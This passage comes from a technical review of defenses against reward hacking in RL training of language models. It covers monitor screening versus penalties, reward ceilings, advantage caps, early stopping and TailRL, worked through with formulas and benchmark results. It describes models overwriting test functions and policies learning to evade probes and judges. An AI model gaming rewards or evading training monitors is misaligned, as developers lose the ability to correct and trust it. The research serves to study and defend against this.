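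With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Under screening, the models increasingly overwrote the test function while also giving a correct answer. The monitor didn't classify this as hacking, so those rollouts stayed in the update and reinforced the behavior.

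Imperfect monitors widened the difference between screening and the penalty. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, though, screening scored 2.3 points higher on programming, because a false alarm only discards a good rollout instead of penalizing it.

Screening is fragile because removing most exploits can raise the advantage of any it misses. Suppose a group of 16 has eight successful exploits and eight honest failures. Under GRPO, each exploit has an advantage of 1. If screening removes seven exploits, the missed one is the only success among the nine remaining rollouts, and its advantage rises to 2.83.

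A penalty can also be too small. Let $R$ be the reward for passing, $P$ the penalty, $c$ the fraction of exploits that the monitor flags, $f$ the fraction of honest attempts it flags by mistake and $p$ the chance that an honest attempt passes. An exploit that always passes earns $R - cP$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $pR - fP$. Honesty pays better only if

$$(c - f)\,P > (1 - p)\,R.$$

If the penalty equals the reward ($P = R$) and the monitor is right 90% of the time on both exploits and honest attempts, honest attempts earn more than exploits on average only when the policy solves more than 20% of them. With a 70% monitor, the threshold rises to 60%. Doubling the penalty with the 90% monitor would make honest attempts earn more at any solve rate, but it would also double the penalty on honest attempts that are wrongly flagged. In the benchmark, the penalty with a simulated 90%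 monitor left an average hack rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack despite the penalty.

However, the outcome didn't depend on accuracy alone. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, was right only about 80% of the time during penalty training but kept hacking at 0%. The researchers suggest that the probe might respond to precursors of hacking, which the simulated monitor couldn't do because its mistakes were random.

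### A policy can learn what the detector misses

Any detector used in training becomes part of what the policy optimizes. Suppose a detector misses 1% of exploits, and missed exploits earn a reward of 1 while caught ones earn 0. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, as in the earlier example, the optimal policy would raise the missed exploits' share of all exploits from 1% to 99.6%, and the detector would then catch almost none.

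Each defense can fail in a different way. An exploit can evade SignCert-PO by moving along the reward model's preferred direction, and it can evade InfoRM's distance penalty by staying close to the original responses in the compressed space. Advantage Modification compares shortcut scores within a group, so if all eight rollouts are exploits, training favors those with the lowest shortcut scores. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this on models trained without the penalty.

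The December 2025 benchmark produced suggestive evidence of evasion. In runs where hacking broke out, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training, while in the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. The researchers also saw responses that looked like attempts to evade the probe and the language-model judge, though in too few runs to be sure. The judge's accuracy at identifying hacks was 67% on saved examples but only about 50% during training. In one run, the probe screened out more than half of all rollouts, which gave the exploits it missed more influence over the remaining update.

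*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also treats evasion as a risk of training against a monitor. Its environments include a medical chat in which the model can earn reward through flattery. Evasion could be harder to notice there than in programming, where a hidden test can check whether the answer is correct. A developer could keep a second detector out of training and watch whether its results begin to differ from the monitor's, but this would miss an exploit that evaded both.

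Researchers are also looking for evidence of reward hacking in gradients. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses training in which the reward depends only on the final outcome and does not constrain the reasoning before it. Gradient evidence would be available even when an exploit and a correct answer both score 1.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Hu, Ward and colleagues confine the influence of flagged rollouts to removable parameters instead of penalizing them. A flagged exploit keeps its reward during training, which removes one incentive for the policy to switch to a form that the monitor misses. However, an exploit that the monitor does miss can still influence the parameters that remain.

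## Fewer exploits, or slower learning?

A defense that shrinks updates can lower the number of exploits after 1,000 training steps in two ways. It can change the policy that training is heading toward, or it can slow training toward the same policy. We can work out which happens for an idealized policy that can give every response any probability.

### Without a KL penalty, the exploit still wins

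If training maximizes the average reward and nothing else, the final policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Now replace the reward $r$ with $f(r)$, where $f$ is strictly increasing. Because

$$f(r(y)) > f(r(y')) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r(y) > r(y'),$$

the same response still comes first. A sigmoid, a logarithm or a change of scale therefore can't stop an exploit that has the highest score. Pop-Art, the normalization from the Atari experiments, also limits the size of updates without changing the best action. As with value rescaling in Atari, this holds only if a response always gets the same score.

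A transform does change how quickly an exploit takes over. Suppose each update multiplies a response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the response's advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two responses' rewards differ by $D$, the odds of the higher-reward response against the other grow by a factor of $e^{\eta D}$ per update. An exploit that scores 10 leads a legitimate answer that scores 1 by 9 points. A sigmoid shrinks that lead to 0.27, so the exploit needs about 33 times as many updates to raise its odds by the same factor.

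Legitimate learning slows down too, but less than the exploit does. An answer that scores 1 gains on an answer that scores 0 about 4.3 times more slowly. If a developer makes the steps 4.3 times larger to compensate, the exploit still takes 7.7 times as long as it did with raw rewards. The delay could be long enough to protect a short training run.

A hard ceiling behaves differently because it isn't strictly increasing. Every response at or above the ceiling gets the same reward, so training no longer favors one over another. If legitimate answers at or above the ceiling start out 99 times as common as exploits, exploits end up with about 1% of the probability. But if only exploits reach the ceiling, they still end up with all of it.

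### With a KL penalty, a bound can change the destination

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so the size of the exploit's lead affects the final policy. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of 0.0001 and a reward of 10, every other response is legitimate with a reward of 1, and $\beta = 1$. The exploit's final share is

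$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{10}}{0.0001\,e^{10} + 0.9999\,e^{1}} \approx \frac{2.20}{2.20 + 2.72} \approx 45\%.$$

A ceiling of 2 replaces $e^{10}$ with $e^2$, which lowers the share to about 0.03%. The last column of the table gives the factor by which each setting still raises the odds of a legitimate reward of 1 over a reward of 0.

| Setting | Exploit's final share | Preference for 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|
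| Raw reward, $\beta = 1$ | 45% | 2.7 |
| Raw reward, $\beta = 1$, half the learning rate | 45%, but later | 2.7 |
| Ceiling of 2, $\beta = 1$ | 0.03% | 2.7 |
| Raw reward, $\beta = 9$ | 0.03% | 1.1 |
| Sigmoid of the reward, $\beta = 0.23$ | 0.03% | 2.7 |

A penalty of 9 suppresses the exploit as much as the ceiling does, but it also removes most of the incentive to improve ordinary answers, which the ceiling leaves intact. This is the best theoretical case for bounding a reward, because no change to the learning rate or the penalty does both. However, under the ceiling, an excellent answer that started at 0.01% and deserved its 10 points would also end at 0.03%.

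The ceiling works here because $\beta$ is as large as the lead the exploit keeps under it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same ceiling of 2, the exploit ends with 69% of the probability. Real training runs often use much smaller penalties. Fu and colleagues list 0.005 for the experiments with PAR, their sigmoid reward. If the reference response scores 0, training to the optimum with that penalty would multiply the odds of an exploit that scores 10 over an answer that scores 1 by about $e^{54}$. The exploit would take over almost completely, so PAR's policies probably stayed good because training stopped far short of the optimum. PAR substantially protects only legitimate answers that already score highly. The odds of an exploit that scores 20 over an answer that scores 5 would grow by a factor of just 3.8.

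GRPO can cancel the ceiling's effect on the destination as well as its effect on the update. Many implementations add the KL penalty separately, after normalizing the rewards. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation $s$ then has the same effect on the final policy as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. If an exploit with frequency $p$ leads all other responses by $D$, then $s = D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the ratio that determines the exploit's final share becomes

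$$\frac{D}{\beta s} = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The result no longer depends on the lead $D$. In the example with $\beta = 1$ and large groups, the exploit settles at about 3% whether it scores 10 or 2. Without GRPO's division, a raw score of 10 would give the exploit 45%, so the division helps in that case, but it also makes the ceiling useless.

### Most of the takeover happens at ordinary advantages

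Limits on the advantage have a further problem, which is timing, because an exploit's advantage is large only while the exploit is rare. For pass/fail rewards under GRPO, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the successes in a batch of $B$ rollouts, where $p$ is the share that succeed, and gets

$$Bp\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = B\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same relation for a single group and shows that failures have an equal total in the opposite direction. The table applies the formula to an exploit on a problem that the policy never solves legitimately.

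| Exploit's share of rollouts | Advantage of each exploit | Total push per rollout in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The total push toward exploits peaks when half the rollouts are exploits, and each one then has an advantage of only 1. Capping positive advantages at 1 removes nine tenths of the push when exploits make up 1% of rollouts, two thirds when they make up 10%, and none when they make up 50% or more.

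We can estimate the delay with the same multiplicative update as before. Under that rule the exploit's share changes by about

$$\eta\,p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{pass}} - A_{\text{fail}})$$

per update. With $\eta = 0.05$ and groups large enough to sample the exploit reliably, it takes 27 updates to rise from 1% to 50% without a cap and 68 with one. Both runs then need another 27 updates to reach 99%. The cap makes the first half of the takeover two and a half times as long and has no effect on the second half.

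Some formulas shift the push away from rare successes. *Don't Let Gains FADE* describes Skew-R, a variant by Thrampoulidis and colleagues in which the total push is proportional to $p(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Each success has a relative weight of 0.10 when $p$ is 1% and 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, so a new exploit gets a weaker push than a common one, and so does a new correct solution.

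### What a fair test would compare

A defense should have to beat simpler ways of restraining the policy. Four comparisons would cover most of them:

- The undefended algorithm at lower learning rates. These runs show what slower learning achieves by itself. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence doesn't fully replace them, because smaller steps can follow a different path to the same distance.
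- The undefended algorithm with stronger KL penalties. A useful defense should reach higher true quality than these runs at the same KL divergence.
- The undefended algorithm at its best checkpoint. If the defended run never does better than this, the defense has only extended the period in which it is safe to stop.
- The defense's own weights, shuffled among the rollouts in each batch. Shuffling preserves the average weight but breaks the link between a response and its weight. If shuffled weights work as well as the real ones, the defense isn't picking out exploits.

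Researchers could then plot true quality against KL divergence and against proxy reward. The second plot needs the raw proxy score for every method, because a score of 0.9 after a sigmoid can't be compared with a raw score of 6. Counting known exploits would show whether a model with higher average quality still uses some of them. They would also need to choose each method's settings without the gold model that scores the final result, since a developer won't have one.

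### When early stopping is enough

Early stopping is the competing defense that takes the least extra work, and it has its own theory. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, where they could compute policies almost exactly. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in growing amounts of the other to make progressively less accurate proxies. As they optimized each proxy more strongly, true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

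The explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by a vector $v$ that lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the dot product of $v$ with the vector of rewards $R$. Optimization at first moves $v$ straight along the proxy's direction. Eventually $v$ reaches a limit, for example because the policy has stopped taking some action entirely, and can then move only along the boundary of the possible vectors. Each new limit turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and after some turn the path may start to reduce the true reward.

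Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle $\theta$. If the policy moves within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction, it also moves within 90° of the true reward's direction, so the true reward can't fall. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop at the first step where

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\lVert \text{change in } v \rVert} < \sin\theta\, \lVert R \rVert,$$

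where $R$ is the part of the proxy reward that can affect the choice of policy. With $\theta = 30°$, training stops once the proxy reward rises at less than half its maximum possible rate. With $\theta = 10°$, the threshold is 17% of that rate. They prove that if the gains shrink steadily during training, this is the best stopping point for the worst true reward within the angle $\theta$.

The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because it guards against a fall in any reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy, it often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was accurate.

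The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues still requires knowing how wrong the proxy is. If the chosen $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Choosing the level of a ceiling, or the quantile in SignCert-PO, requires a similar guess. The vector $v$ also takes a lot of resources to estimate in large environments, so developers of language models would more likely stop when a separate measure of quality starts to fall.

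### How the earlier defenses do on this test

Few experiments include more than one or two of these comparisons. The table lists each comparison's basis, its main gap and the conclusion its result supports.

| Defense | Basis of comparison | Main gap | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid reward | Equal KL divergence | No lower learning rate | More than delay |
| WARM | Equal KL divergence | No lower learning rate | More than delay |
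| PAR | Equal number of training examples | No comparison at equal KL divergence | Mostly delay |
| GRPO-Guard | Equal steps and nearly equal proxy reward | Standard method kept the higher learning rate | Probably more than delay |
| SignCert-PO | Range of KL divergences and penalties | No lower learning rate; gold model chose the settings | More than delay in some settings |
| InfoRM's distance penalty | Head-to-head with a KL penalty | No comparison at equal KL divergence | Probably more than delay |
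| Advantage Modification | Equal steps, learning rate and penalty | No early stopping | Fewer exploits at equal steps |
| Median and other robust baselines | Equal or similar numbers of rollouts | No measure of exploitation | Better accuracy |
| Reward clipping in Atari | Game score | No measure of exploitation | More stable training |

SignCert-PO comes closest to the full test. On summaries with Pythia 1B, Ono and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL divergence. Plain training peaked at a divergence of about 100, and SignCert-PO finished with a higher gold reward than that peak at a fraction of the divergence. They also tried penalties for plain training up to 20 times as strong as the one they chose, and none gave a better final result. At each divergence they compared, the reward model was more accurate on SignCert-PO's responses. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, while under plain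 training it fell toward 50%, which is chance. Every run used the same learning rate, so part of SignCert-PO's improvement could still come from smaller or less noisy steps.

PAR does worse when compared with early stopping. In one of Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiments, with Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR finished near 62%. Stopping the undefended run at its peak would have beaten PAR's final policy. (The decline also means that removing PPO's critic doesn't always prevent hacking.) With Qwen3-4B-Base, where no hacking appeared, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

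Delay still has some practical value. Under PAR, the training reward levels off while the win rate is still high, so a developer can use the plateau as a signal to stop training without needing a judge. There is no such signal with the raw reward, which keeps rising as the win rate collapses.

Early stopping would be an especially informative control for Advantage Modification. Wu and Tang trained for 200 steps, but successful hacking became dominant only after about step 25. A checkpoint from just before then might have a low hack rate and much of the defended model's programming ability. Their runs also used a KL penalty of only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might achieve part of the defense's effect.

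### The price in rare correct answers

A rule based only on the score weakens a rare correct solution as much as a rare exploit. In the calculation with a cap of 1, a correct solution that starts at 1% of responses also needs 68 updates to reach half of them, up from 27 without the cap. For a solution that starts at one in 1,000, the number rises from 30 to 112. The cap therefore slows learning most on the problems where the policy has the most to learn.

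How much a method favors rare successes depends on the slope of its objective. The table compares the slopes of four objectives at different pass rates.

| Pass rate | Median of three | Average reward | GRPO | Logarithm of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 1 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Bay and Yearick describe GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts as the downside of a tradeoff. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the estimate about equally noisy at every pass rate, but it also gives more weight to prompts with very high or very low pass rates. Moving left in the table weakens learning from rare exploits and rare solutions equally, and moving right strengthens both.

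A cap on advantages doesn't favor a correct solution over an exploit on the same prompt. Both score 1 and get the same capped advantage, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the cap applies to more correct solutions than exploits, the exploit's share grows, as it did when Wu and Tang capped the number of correct rollouts.

Researchers could measure how much a defense slows legitimate learning by training with and without it on problems whose reward they trust, then counting how many initially rare solutions the policy learns in each case. Average accuracy is a poor substitute because a policy can lose its rarest successes while improving on everything else.

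### Methods that give rare successes more weight

Other research pushes training toward the upper tail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes $\log p$ instead of the pass rate $p$, and proves that the gradient for a prompt is the average of $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi$ over the successful rollouts. If one rollout in 1,000 succeeds, that rollout alone determines the gradient's direction.

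Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to rewards with many possible values. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a response scores above a threshold $\tau$, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average reward equals the area under $p(\tau)$. Their method, TailRL, maximizes

$$J = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

which gives each threshold a weight of $1/p(\tau)$. The gradient of $J$ also equals a sum over $k$ of the gradients for the best of $k$ attempts, each with weight $1/k$, so training improves the results of drawing many samples.

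With a finite group, TailRL splits the credit for each threshold equally among the rollouts that score above it. Sort the $N$ rewards from lowest to highest. The weights are then

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N - i + 1}, \qquad r_{(0)} = \omega_{(0)} = 0,$$

and the advantage is the weight minus the group's average weight. The next table applies this to the earlier group of scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 20, where the 20 comes from an exploit. (Dividing all the scores by 20 to fit the range from 0 to 1 would leave the proportions unchanged.) The ordinary weight is the response's share of the average, $r/8$.

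| Score | Ordinary weight | TailRL weight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 7.4 times |

The exploit's share of the total weight rises from 77% to 93%. With pass/fail rewards, a lone pass in a group of eight gets seven times the advantage of a pass in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under GRPO and 1.75 times under Dr. GRPO.

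The number of rollouts also changes the objective. Before TailRL subtracts the average, a threshold that the policy exceeds with probability $p$ has weight $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts. At $p = 1\%$, the weight is 1 for a single rollout, 14.9 for 16 rollouts and close to 100 for very large $N$.

### What TailRL gained

Ramasubramanian and colleagues got their clearest evidence about rare successes from text mazes. A small model had to find a shortest path through a 17-by-17 grid, with partial credit for progress toward the goal. They trained from seven starting points, at which the model found a shortest path in 0.012% to 0.83% of attempts. At the lowest rate, with 4,096 rollouts per training step, the model fully succeeds about once every two steps. TailRL learned from the weakest starting points, where GRPO and RLOO (a similar method that uses the other rollouts'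 average reward as its baseline) didn't learn reliably. The gap narrowed when successes were more common.

TailRL also needed enough rollouts. Starting from a success rate of about 0.02%, it learned almost nothing with four rollouts per maze but improved sharply with 16.

In a task where a vision-language model had to click the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but TailRL did better with repeated attempts. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed 8 attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 4. Each result comes from one training run.

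The largest gains came on a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite a slow but correct C++ program to run faster. A rewrite that failed any test got a reward of 0, and any other rewrite got a reward equal to its speedup over the original. Copying the input therefore gave a safe reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

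The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their programs passed the tests, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote fewer correct programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On new problems, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original program, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 times for RLOO.

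A ceiling on the reward could have made copying the best strategy under the training objective. Suppose an attempted rewrite works one time in four and then runs seven times as fast. Its average reward is 1.75, compared with 1 for copying. With a ceiling of 2, the average drops to 0.5, which is less than the reward for copying. The earlier result about increasing transforms doesn't prevent this, because the model can't choose a working rewrite with certainty.

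### Did TailRL reward exploits too?

The experiments provide little evidence about exploitation, because most of the rewards were hard to exploit. In the mazes, a response gets the full reward exactly when it follows a shortest path. On screenshots, the main success measure is whether the click lands inside the target.

The programming task allows more exploits, and Ramasubramanian and colleagues took some precautions. They ran each rewrite on all the usable tests and timed it on a simulated processor, so random variation in speed couldn't produce false gains. But the final evaluation used the same kind of reward as training. A program that passed the available tests but failed on other inputs would count as a success, and picking the best of 1,024 attempts would favor such programs if they ran faster.

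The paper's sample rewrite is legitimate, but it shows how a reward for speed can mislead. The original program computes the edit distance between two strings. TailRL's version fills the same table with the same calculation but runs 27 times as fast, because it has simpler input code and doesn't first set about a million table entries to zero. The untrained model's best rewrite also skipped that step but kept the original input code, and it ran 5 times as fast. Both changes save a fixed amount of time, so much of the speedup probably depends on the test inputs being short.

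All the language-model experiments also ran without a KL penalty, so nothing kept the policy close to its starting point once it found a high score. In the mazes, TailRL learned a behavior that the starting policy produced about once in 8,000 attempts. With a flawed reward, TailRL could learn an equally rare exploit just as well, where GRPO might never have learned it.
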